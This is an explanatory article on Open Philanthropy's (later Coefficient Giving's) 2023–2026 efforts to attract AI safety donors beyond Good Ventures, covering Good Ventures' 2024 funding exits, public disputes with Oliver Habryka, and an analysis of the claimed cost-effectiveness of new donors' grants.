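# Open Philanthropy's calls for more AI safety funders beyond Good Ventures

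## What did Open Philanthropy ask for, and when?

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, compares charitable causes and advises donors on which grants to make. Since 2015 it has directed money to AI safety, the technical research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of human control. Most of that money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Between 2023 and 2025 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, and several of his colleagues said publicly that the field also needed other donors. Both their requests and the people they addressed changed over those two years.

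### How the money moves

Staff at Open Philanthropy look for promising work, investigate it and recommend a grant. Good Ventures then decides whether to fund it. Good Ventures has no full-time staff and says it relies on research from two organisations, Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2023 it paid for $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and about $4 million of grants in other areas that interested it.

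Open Philanthropy influences how Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune is spent, but it is not a foundation and does not ultimately control the money, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). In the earliest days, staff emailed Tuna to get a grant approved. Later they settled many questions themselves. In early 2024, Berger wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved again, so their views would shape some decisions the staff would recently have made alone.

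Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handles AI governance and policy, wrote in a forum post (lukeprog 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*) that his colleagues regularly advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures on catastrophic risks. Those donors declined most of the recommendations, but between them they often funded the recommended groups. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, replied that people should stop using the phrase "OP is funding X". He wrote that Good Ventures had once turned down almost nothing, so a recommendation effectively meant a grant. After the foundation began to refuse whole kinds of work, he argued, recommendations in those areas depended on a looser set of donors with their own preferences. Muehlhauser agreed about the phrase and said his team was already trying to stop using it.

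### How the field came to lean on one donor

When Open Philanthropy began recommending AI safety grants in 2015, few other philanthropists were interested in the field. The FTX Future Fund, set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly became a second large funder. It gave to work on AI and pandemic risks and supported some of the same organisations as Good Ventures. FTX collapsed amid fraud in late 2022, and the Future Fund closed. Some recipients had made plans based on grants that the fund promised but never paid, and others had to return money.

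Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually. Berger said the collapse cut the organisation's estimate of future funding for global catastrophic risks, which covers its AI and pandemic work, by more than a factor of two. The staff also assume by default that returns to grantmaking are logarithmic, which means that halving a field's funding doubles the good that an extra dollar does. On that assumption, an extra dollar from the remaining donors had become more than twice as valuable. However, the lost money was mostly money the organisation had expected in the future, and Berger called the original forecast very wrong in hindsight.

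Two years later, the field still depended heavily on Good Ventures. Benjamin Todd, who had just helped another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, choose its grants, estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd wrote that even organisations Good Ventures was willing to support often got 80 percent of their funding from it, which he called an extreme degree of centralisation.

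### A match for small donors, August 2023

Open Philanthropy's first concrete step involved two existing grantmakers run by EA Funds, a group that grew out of the effective altruism movement. The Long-Term Future Fund pays for small projects on AI and other catastrophic risks, and the EA Infrastructure Fund supports the movement itself. Both took donations from the public, but Open Philanthropy provided 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and 84 percent of the EA Infrastructure Fund's, according to Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund who writes as Linch (2023). The chairs of both funds also worked at Open Philanthropy.

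In August 2023 the two organisations announced that they would separate. The chairs would step down, and Open Philanthropy would stop making fixed grants to the funds. Instead, for six months it would add two dollars to every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund, so each fund had to raise $1.75 million elsewhere to receive the full amount. Gifts from the very largest donors did not count towards the match. Claire Zabel, the Open Philanthropy program officer who explained the terms, worried that including them would make the funds more dependent on the field's current major donors.

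The two sides hoped that small projects would rely less on a single funder, that grantmakers with different views would have money to act on them, and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Each also wanted some protection from the other's mistakes. Linch mentioned that Open Philanthropy wanted to limit risks to its reputation. The match also appealed to donors because, under the old system, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less, so that the donor was in effect paying for something else Open Philanthropy wanted to fund.

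By September 13 the Long-Term Future Fund had raised about $1.1 million and the Infrastructure Fund about $500,000, before matching. By December 21, 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had used up its match, but the Infrastructure Fund had drawn only about $1.3 million of its $3.5 million. EA Funds' staff expected the Infrastructure Fund to fall short of the full match when the offer ended in late January.

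Open Philanthropy matched outside donations at two dollars to one, so it supplied two thirds of every matched sum, a larger share than the 40 percent it had contributed to the Long-Term Future Fund the year before. The scheme therefore did not make the funds less reliant on Open Philanthropy's money in any simple sense, but it did let outside donors decide how much of the money on offer each fund would get.

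### The warnings of 2024

By the time of Berger's annual review of March 27, 2024, ChatGPT had made AI a matter of public debate, governments had begun to act on its risks, and journalists were asking whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the discussion. Berger thought the questions fair. He answered that his organisation's grantees disagreed deeply with one another, that he wanted "a broader range of organizations and funders" to take up the subject, and that Open Philanthropy was already trying to bring in more donors. He did not name an amount or address a particular kind of donor. The review did mention a plan to try out a fund with several donors, but it was for the organisation's global health work.

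Less than three months later, in June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would exit a handful of sub-causes (lines of work within its larger focus areas) that together made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. Good Ventures wrote that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff. It hoped that other donors would take on some of the work and that fields would end up with "more diversified bases of funding".

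Berger shared the news with the effective altruism community on June 14. In Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, he apologised to the grantees who had lost support and called such heavy reliance on one funder, especially for catastrophic risks, a "structural risk". He expected new donors to reduce that risk by making the field better able to survive the loss of one funder. He also expected them to spare Good Ventures some of the time and energy it spent because it was so much larger than other funders, which might make it a steadier supporter.

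In the same post, Berger explained that Open Philanthropy had always planned to help Good Ventures reach its spending targets first and serve other donors afterwards, and that the exits had brought the second stage forward. He was looking for someone to lead a new partnerships team, and he invited philanthropists who wanted advice on giving more than $1 million a year in new cause areas to get in touch. He also expected the best remaining opportunities for other funders to improve, because Open Philanthropy would be more selective about what it recommended to Good Ventures.

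Muehlhauser's post followed on November 14, 2024. He wrote it mainly to correct what he saw as misconceptions about which AI work Open Philanthropy supported and why, but he also said more than Berger had about what the field should look like. He hoped for "multiple GV-scale funders for AI GCR work", meaning several donors as large as Good Ventures funding work on catastrophic risks from AI, each with its own strengths and strategies. These could be new philanthropists or established foundations that took up the subject. He said he would welcome them even if they did not share Open Philanthropy's priorities or work with it. Some recipients would be better off with such donors. A policy group outside the United States may do better with local money, for example, and other groups may prefer a funder without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies.

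The post expressed a hope but did not yet make anyone an offer, and Habryka thought it understated how much things had changed. In the replies, he said that Good Ventures accounted for at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, both for the organisation as a whole and for his own team.

### The pitch of 2025

Four months later, in the annual review *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (March 6, 2025), Berger (2025) wrote that donors other than Good Ventures had accounted for about 15 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Neither his estimate nor Habryka's is specific to AI safety, and the two measure somewhat different things because Habryka wanted to leave out grants that a donor would have made without advice.

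The review made collaboration with other donors "a top priority for us in 2025" and set out what they could buy into:

- Pooled funds, in which several donors pay into one pot and a single team makes the grants. Open Philanthropy had started its first in 2024, the Lead Exposure Action Fund, with $104 million to spend over four years on lead poisoning.
- Flexible contributions from an individual donor to an Open Philanthropy program, which are quicker to arrange but usually bring in less.
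- Advice on particular grants. Open Philanthropy had recommended grants worth tens of millions of dollars to dozens of donors in this way.
- Help with choosing causes in the first place, mostly for people new to philanthropy.

Liz Givens, a fundraiser with two decades of experience, had joined in December 2024 to run the partnerships work. Berger now described this work mainly as the fulfillment of a long-held plan. He said Good Ventures was approaching the rate of spending its founders wanted, so Open Philanthropy could turn to the other donors it had always intended to serve. The plan may well have been old, but Berger's post from the previous June shows that Good Ventures' exits had also sped it up.

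Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made its direct appeal on AI on October 2, 2025, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Berger and Givens wrote it, according to the newsletter editor Klemin (2025) in *Open Philanthropy Update*. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* asked people able to give $250,000 a year or more to contact the partnerships team. Berger's March review had said that Open Philanthropy typically advised donors looking to give at least $1 million a year. The lower figure was not entirely new for AI, because Todd had already told readers planning to give $250,000 a year that they could approach Open Philanthropy.

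Berger and Givens gave four reasons for new donors to fund AI safety. Some outstanding opportunities fall outside what Good Ventures is willing to fund. Many organisations, especially in policy, need a more varied set of donors to do their work well. Independent funders can make bets that Open Philanthropy would miss. The field also has too little money for the size of the risks. For these reasons, they wrote, Open Philanthropy could typically offer an outside donor grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the last ones it would make with its budget.

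In June 2024 Open Philanthropy described the dominance of one donor as a danger to the organisations that depended on it. By October 2025 it was also presenting that dominance as a reason a new donor's money would go unusually far. The rest of the October essay is addressed to such donors. A long middle part recounts what earlier grants had achieved, including Epoch AI's public data on AI trends and MATS, a training program for safety researchers. Open Philanthropy then offers donors a portfolio of grants suited to their interests, help in evaluating opportunities, and introductions to pooled funds run by other organisations. It usually advised AI safety donors on their separate giving, because policy groups benefit from having funders that outsiders can tell apart, and it did not propose to pool the new money in a fund of its own.

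On November 18, 2025, less than seven weeks after the essay, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) says it had worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and many people still thought the two were the same organisation. It changed its name to show other donors that they were welcome. Coefficient Giving (2025) also announced that day that it had turned its program areas, including its AI work, into funds that several donors can join. It still offers separate portfolios to donors who prefer to choose each grant themselves. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had by then given more than $300 million over two years on the organisation's recommendation, most of it for global health.

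## Why did Good Ventures leave some areas, and what happened to them?

The exits that Good Ventures announced in June 2024 accounted for less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. The foundation was not closing any whole program, and it generally expected to keep increasing its giving in existing areas, but by default it would not take on new causes in the near term. Five percent of its 2023 giving would be about $29 million a year. A grant that is tiny for Good Ventures can be most of a small organisation's income, so these figures don't show how much of their income the affected groups lost.

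Good Ventures said it had taken on too much by adding many focus areas and strategies in a couple of years. Each new cause took its leaders' time and energy, and its earlier plans had not allowed enough for that. It told grantees that the decision to leave did not reflect the value of their work, and it acknowledged that it was very likely passing up good opportunities. Good Ventures made the decision itself, and Berger said in the forum discussion that the foundation had not left Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits.

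### Which work lost its funding

Neither organisation published a list of the exits. Berger gave one example in his forum post, though it was a new area rather than one Good Ventures was leaving. His staff had wanted to explore research on digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.

One commenter knew of four affected areas: digital minds, gene editing, wild animal welfare and the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. A few months later, a member of the research organisation Rethink Priorities wrote that Good Ventures had stopped funding the organisation's work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. The same person estimated that Rethink Priorities had also lost significant funding for research on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative.

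Most public information about the AI-related exits comes from Habryka, who had received an email about the changes and heard more from others. He concluded that Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend grants to his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure. In a separate comment, he listed other groups he believed were in the same position, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. He was confident of the broad trend but warned that he might have details wrong.

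The organizations on his list were also in different situations. For example, he explained that the Alignment Research Center was avoiding Open Philanthropy's money because of a conflict of interest. Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, later said that Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and would do so again, depending on how much more money the center could use.

### Moskovitz's reasons

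Moskovitz answered questions at length under Berger's post. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Aceso Under Glass' page for a podcast interview with Habryka, says he later deleted his account, so his comments now appear without his name. He also asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing him, because he felt readers kept reducing his reasons to one.

One reason was public relations. Habryka had suggested that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value some of the work, and that they also wanted to avoid projects that could hurt their reputation or cause them trouble by being "weird" in other ways. Moskovitz replied that he thought all of the work was valuable in expectation. He at first called the second guess basically right, but withdrew the remark when readers took it to be about reputation alone. He wrote that "PR risk" was "an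 unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He was also short of energy, attention and political influence, which he found "more finite than capital".

Moskovitz said that nearly every cause took some of his energy, which he found harder to spend where he lacked conviction. He had long deferred to others as the giving expanded, and each new area made the problem a little worse. Good Ventures therefore cut areas where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was greatest. He did not reject digital minds as a moral question. He said it needed little money at that stage and hoped for a funder who would also take part in the intellectual and public debate about it. He himself felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety".

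Moskovitz also felt responsible for whatever his money paid for, even indirectly. One commenter suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker, so that it could truthfully say it did not make the choices. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but the team told him that critics would not accept the separation. He gave the example of San Francisco, where people blamed him for backing the district attorney Chesa Boudin. In 2019 Good Ventures had made a grant to a group that later supported Boudin through work unrelated to the grant. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and a public statement changed little. He argued that more funders would help because they would share the work of making and defending decisions.

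Habryka doubted that this differed much from his own account. In the podcast he argued that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. From then on, Habryka said, a project had to be *obviously* safe for that reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Aceso Under Glass called the episode "pretty one sided". Open Philanthropy had declined to record an episode but sent a written response. A reader objected in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected Habryka's explanation. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but confirmed the broad picture.

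Reputation clearly mattered, since the Boudin story is almost entirely about it, but it does not explain everything Moskovitz described. He also wrote that he was tired of discovering he had paid to give somebody he loathed a platform, which would bother him even if nobody else found out. Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism in the previous year had concerned work that Good Ventures would keep funding, such as AI risk. Moskovitz agreed that the criticism would continue and said only that he would rather have less of it.

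### The exchange with Habryka

Habryka objected first to how Good Ventures had described the exits. He argued that when a funder drops a sub-cause, an organisation should lose funding for that work but remain eligible for the rest. Yet Lightcone seemed to be shut out altogether, even though it worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still supported. He called this a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions, and feared that researchers would learn which conclusions to avoid. He said people studied digital minds because they thought the answers would affect how AI turned out, and that nobody could know in advance what they would find.

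Moskovitz did not deny that the cuts were blunt. Good Ventures had first tried to "take a scalpel to the problem", but he could not tell when a grant was made whether he would later regret it. He could not get to know every grantee and no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to rely on it, so he concluded that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". Habryka found this summary reasonable, though he thought Berger's post should have made the blacklist element clearer. The two men largely agreed that at least some groups lost support partly because of the community they belonged to.

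That community was the rationalists, the network of writers and researchers around LessWrong. Many of them practise "decoupling", or judging a person's argument on one subject separately from their views on others. Moskovitz thought the habit made room for people with fringe opinions. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", he wrote, even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance. Habryka replied that rationalists were very selective about whom they respected.

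They also disagreed about how the exits would affect other donors. Habryka thought unusual ideas had attracted the technology entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who were among the field's other large funders. He expected fewer people like them to take an interest if support for such ideas ended. Moskovitz doubted that the three would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's earlier grants. He suspected that a different approach could have attracted a much larger group of donors, and he said the movement had been growing less appealing to other funders. Neither man had a way to test his view. The three examples show that some large donors like unusual ideas, but not how many others those ideas put off.

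Habryka also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged his years of work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to let donors besides Tallinn distribute money to the field. When he asked for money to develop and run Lightspeed, they told him after six months of delays that they would not fund anything at Lightcone except LessWrong. Another commenter found it natural to leave these projects to Tallinn, who was already paying for them. Habryka agreed that this was not a crazy decision, but said the refusal had contributed substantially to his choice to stop working on Lightspeed.

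Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded Habryka from seeking more funders. He agreed the field had lost time and wrote that he would "accept a good deal of responsibility" for it. He had felt the field was on its way to having many funders while FTX was giving, and he became preoccupied with the problem again once FTX was gone.

Even so, Habryka doubted that a new large donor should work through Open Philanthropy. He expected its staff to consider Moskovitz's reputation no matter who was paying, and he thought a donor bringing more than about $200 million would do better to hire some of them into a separate organisation. Moskovitz replied that his apparent power over Open Philanthropy came from the lack of other funders, not formal control, and offered to leave its board. If he was right, each additional donor would make Open Philanthropy's advice more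 independent, but the first ones would have to join before it was independent.

### The dispute over right-of-center policy

Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", which he attributed to Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party. He argued that groups that depended on the money would avoid working with conservatives, and that AI policy would become more partisan as a result. Others pointed out that Open Philanthropy had supported immigration work at the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and, in 2021, a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. Neither case concerned AI, and the 2021 grant came well before the change Habryka described.

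In his November 2024 forum post, lukeprog called AI policy work that engages conservatives "especially urgent and neglected" and said his team regularly recommended such work "to several funders". A commenter named Jason noticed that he had not named Good Ventures among them. Jason did not object to a donor avoiding causes that conflicted with its values, but he wrote that people need to know what a funder so important to their field will not fund. Somebody who cares about an area it excludes might decide to earn money and donate it instead of working there.

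Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said the boundaries were fuzzy, might shift, and were much less strict than Habryka had claimed. Good Ventures was still paying for plenty of work that involved Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships for people going into technology policy. Another commenter asked which kinds of advocacy he meant but got no answer in the thread.

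Muehlhauser did not think the restriction should change what people did, because the work was not short of money. Other donors had millions of dollars available for it, perhaps tens of millions. His team had searched for years and found only a few proposals with enough expected benefit per dollar for it to recommend a grant. Habryka disagreed. He pointed out that the other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy recommended, so founders still had good reason to stay away from the political right. He also thought Muehlhauser rarely met the people who could do this work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

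Both accounts could be true. Founders who expect a refusal may never write a proposal, and a grantmaker would then see a shortage of good ones. Deterrence probably isn't the whole explanation, because Muehlhauser's team had been looking for years and Habryka dated the change at Good Ventures to 2023 or 2024. But Muehlhauser acknowledged that most people in AI policy were left of center, as were most of their contacts. Open Philanthropy had done much to build that field, so its earlier grants may have helped create the shortage.

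### Replacement funding and the partial return

Other donors soon replaced some of the lost funding. lukeprog reported that by November 2024, Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors over the past year to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. He did not name the groups or say how much of their lost income they had recovered. Rethink Priorities had raised some money for its work on digital sentience but had no long-term commitments.

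Work on digital minds got more organised replacement funding in May 2025, eleven months after Good Ventures' exits. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025) announced a consortium of three funders: Longview Philanthropy, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. Longview, which advises donors, hosted the project. The consortium offered fellowships for researchers and for people changing careers. It also invited applications, in Longview's *Request for Proposals*, to start new organisations or add programs at existing ones.

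Good Ventures partly reversed its withdrawal that autumn. On October 1, 2025, the day before Open Philanthropy published its appeal for more AI safety donors, Berger wrote that the foundation was now open to recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as macrostrategy (the study of humanity's long-term prospects and priorities). Berger did not think this was a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was already working with more donors who could fund such work. He did not mention Lightcone or the rationalist community.

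Berger announced no grants with the update, and his staff had not yet decided whether to invite public applications on digital minds. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that he did not want the organisation to lose its willingness to bet on "sometimes weird" topics. He also reported that several of its longest-serving researchers on big-picture AI strategy had left in 2025. He was glad that research organisations such as Forethought could host this kind of work, and said Coefficient Giving could support it "in some cases", but did not say whether the money would come from Good Ventures.

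Longview held a second funding round on digital minds in the summer of 2026. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, 2026) asked for more research on whether an AI model could experience anything as good or bad, and on how society should respond if people come to believe it can. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026) says typical grants would start at between $50,000 and $2 million, and describes the small number of people in the field as the main obstacle to progress. Longview did not name the round's donors, so it is unclear whether any of the money came from Good Ventures.

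## Do the arguments for more funders hold?

In its October 2025 appeal, Open Philanthropy claimed that outside donors could typically fund work two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. It attributed this range to its four reasons combined, but published no calculation and did not say how much each reason contributed. The estimate's credibility therefore depends on the strength of those reasons.

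### Grants that Good Ventures will not make

If Good Ventures funded every AI safety grant above its bar, an outside donor could do no better than Good Ventures' marginal grant. A multiple of two to five over that grant therefore means that Good Ventures is passing up some very good grants. The simplest explanation is that it excludes certain kinds of work, leaving even the best projects of those kinds for other donors to fund.

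Todd's estimates from December 2024 offer a rough check. He guessed that groups in the excluded categories had recently been able to reach only about 25 percent of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups had in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round and gave more than $19 million, but Todd still saw funding gaps. For groups that Good Ventures did support, he expected an outside donor to do only "somewhat" better than Good Ventures.

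Todd's range and Open Philanthropy's range overlap between two and three. The ranges are not fully independent, because Todd was also sending large donors to Open Philanthropy. He also drew his numbers from a single round.

Open Philanthropy gave only one example of excluded work: conservative groups working on AI policy. Less than a year earlier, Muehlhauser had said that good proposals were scarcer than money in that area. If he was right, another donor would have added little there until somebody founded more groups.

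The multiple may also leave out the burdens that led Good Ventures to drop some of this work, which a new donor would take on too. A multiple of two is believable for work that Good Ventures still refuses to fund and that people are ready to do, but a multiple of five would need evidence that nobody has published.

### Varied backers for policy groups

Open Philanthropy argued that policy groups have more influence if their funders share their politics or region, for example when conservative donors back a conservative group. Many of its top grantees also wanted to get less than half of their money from any single source.

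A limit of that kind creates what Open Philanthropy called an implicit match. If Good Ventures can supply at most a share *c* of a group's budget and other donors give X dollars, then Good Ventures' contribution, G, can be at most *c* × (G + X). Solving for G gives a maximum of X × *c*/(1 − *c*), so each outside dollar lets Good Ventures give up to *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars. With a cap of 50 percent that is $1, the figure Open Philanthropy gave. It is 50 cents with a cap of one third and $4 with a cap of 80 percent, the share Todd often saw.

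This match does not have to be announced, unlike the formal match of 2023. It works only if the group has already reached its cap and can use more money, and if Good Ventures wants to give more.

Even then, a donor should not count the unlocked dollar in full, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on another grant. Let *v* be the good that a dollar does at the group, measured in units where a dollar in Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1. The outside dollar does *v* directly. With a cap of 50 percent, it also moves one Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth *v*, which adds *v* − 1, for a total of 2*v* − 1.

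| Good done per dollar at the group (marginal grant = 1) | Outside dollar, counting the unlocked dollar in full | Outside dollar, counting only the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |

If the group is no better than Good Ventures' marginal grant, the match adds nothing. If it is 1.5 to 3 times as good, the outside donor gets a return of two to five, the same range Open Philanthropy gives. Nothing published shows that Open Philanthropy reached its range this way. Todd's figure of 1.5 to 3 does not apply to this calculation, because it describes groups that Good Ventures would not fund, and those groups get no match.

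The calculation changes if Good Ventures would otherwise have left the dollar unspent, because the comparison is then with a later grant, which may be worth less. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that delay is very harmful because the politics of AI are taking shape in 2026, and money that arrives later will have much less influence on policy.

There is some evidence that these caps hold groups back. In the comments on Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a reader asked why groups that Coefficient Giving (CG) rated highly still had funding gaps. The first reason Muehlhauser gave was that some were trying to diversify, and "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". Technical groups also care about diversifying their funding. The research organisation FAR.AI announced its 2025 fundraising under the title *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*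 (2026) and named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters.

The argument is weaker on influence. Open Philanthropy did not describe a policy group that had gained or lost influence because of who funded it. Its call for more funders also has a flaw, because its partnerships team was by then advising more than 20 donors on AI safety. If five of those donors funded the same think tank on the team's advice, a journalist could reasonably ask how independent they were. Donors who find their own grants would be more clearly independent.

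### One funder's blind spots

The best evidence against Open Philanthropy here comes from its own account. It committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and Berger wrote in March 2025 that this spending had been too slow. His staff had struggled to hire senior people, and the results of earlier grants had disappointed them. They had also been slow to notice that more capable AI models were making technical research more productive by letting researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems. He thought the organisation had probably also been too slow on information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft and which nobody on the staff had clearly been in charge of.

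Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants then rose, by its own count, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The team had published a detailed request for proposals and changed its approval process to move faster. A few large grants still mattered a great deal. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users, received $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If the 2025 total includes all of that grant, the grant makes up almost a quarter of it.

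A second large funder might have acted sooner, but it would have needed staff too. Favaloro, who set up the new technical team, wrote before the request went out that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back. He added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. The number of grants that followed suggests that many good projects appeared only once a funder asked for them. Meanwhile, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller pooled fund, had been making some technical grants independently, and Open Philanthropy said it was glad of that.

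A second funder can also slow the first one down, as happened with Open Philanthropy's work on lead poisoning, a global health problem. Open Philanthropy had been considering the subject since 2019 and received a report it had commissioned in 2021. GiveWell was already making grants in the area, so Open Philanthropy's staff reasoned that GiveWell "had it covered" and stayed out for the time being. By Berger's count, another two and a half years passed before they took up the work in earnest, and they made only three lead-related grants in that time. GiveWell's presence explains only the first part of the delay. The person who had led GiveWell's lead work joined Open Philanthropy in July 2022, and his new colleagues then spent months on further research and waited for a budget decision. More funders will catch more mistakes only if each of them checks what the others are actually doing.

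How much one donor's judgement matters also depends on that donor's share of the money. Habryka claimed in 2024 that Good Ventures provided at least 95 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. That seems hard to reconcile with Berger's figure of about 15 percent from other donors that year. In 2025, other donors provided over $200 million of more than $1 billion, or roughly a fifth.

Much of the gap comes from how each side counted. Muehlhauser cited the $104 million Lead Exposure Action Fund in reply to Habryka. Habryka spread that sum over the fund's four years, subtracted Good Ventures' contribution and credited Open Philanthropy with half of the rest. That left about $10 million a year, compared with roughly $600 million from Good Ventures. Berger's 15 percent covers money "raised or directed" in 2024, so it may count all four years of the lead fund in that one year. The 2025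 figures imply that outside donors gave or pledged about $100 million in 2024, and the lead fund could account for most of that.

All these figures cover every cause, and Habryka thought Good Ventures' share might be substantially lower in AI governance and policy, which he knew less about. Totals for all causes will be even less informative for 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion. According to TNW, about half of that is going to global health charities that GiveWell recommends.

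*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, provides a better measure by listing what each large AI safety funder gave. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the roughly $550 million listed for 2025, or nearly three quarters. This share is approximate because the list counts some grants twice and omits Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants, but it is still high enough for one organisation's mistakes to affect the whole field.

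### Too little money for the size of the risks

Open Philanthropy's last argument was that AI safety as a whole has too little money, so even well-known opportunities remain worth funding. This argument is based on the logarithmic rule that Berger's staff had applied to the collapse of FTX. Under this rule, the total good is *k* × log(F), where F is the field's funding and *k* is how much the field can achieve with money. An extra dollar then adds *k*/F, so halving the field's funding doubles the value of an extra dollar. The rule assumes that funders pick the best opportunities first.

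Open Philanthropy compared donations to AI safety and security with donations to limit climate change to show how small the AI field was. Philanthropists gave about $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023. Open Philanthropy estimated that this was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI.

Other estimates are lower. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese added up grants from the main funders and got $111.2 million for 2024. Open Philanthropy provided $63.6 million of that, and about $20 million came from two non-philanthropic sources, OpenAI and a US government research program. He counted only work on risks from advanced AI and relied largely on public grant records, while Open Philanthropy may have used a broader definition. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety*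 (2025) roughly estimated safety spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The *Bulletin*'s $550 million is within Open Philanthropy's range, but it is for 2025, after Coefficient Giving's technical grants alone had grown by $111 million.

If Open Philanthropy's estimate of AI safety funding was too high, its comparison understated the gap between climate and AI safety funding. By McAleese's figure, climate work received 80 to 135 times as much as AI safety.

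The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because it covers only F, the money already in each field, and leaves out *k*, how much each field can do with money. A 20-fold gap in funding means a 20-fold gap in the value of an extra dollar only if *k* is the same in both fields. People who think AI is far more dangerous than climate change will think AI's *k* is higher, and others will disagree. Philanthropy is also only part of the funding, since governments and companies pay for work in both fields too.

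AI safety funding has also grown a great deal since the essay came out. The *Bulletin* expects the funders it lists to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than three times the 2025 total. In early 2024 Berger estimated that the number of catastrophic-risk grants above his bar had been growing by around 50 percent a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. If *k* for AI safety grew by 50 percent while funding more than tripled, an extra dollar in 2026 would do less than half as much good as one in 2025. This crude calculation shows how quickly an argument from scarcity can go out of date, although faster AI progress could raise *k* by more than 50 percent.

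### Whether money is the scarce thing

By May 2026 Muehlhauser was describing a shortage of grantmakers rather than funders. Dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, he wrote, but very few people could find and check projects for them. He expected Coefficient Giving to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI in 2026. He estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that if his team hired one person fewer, that money would usually be delayed by a year.

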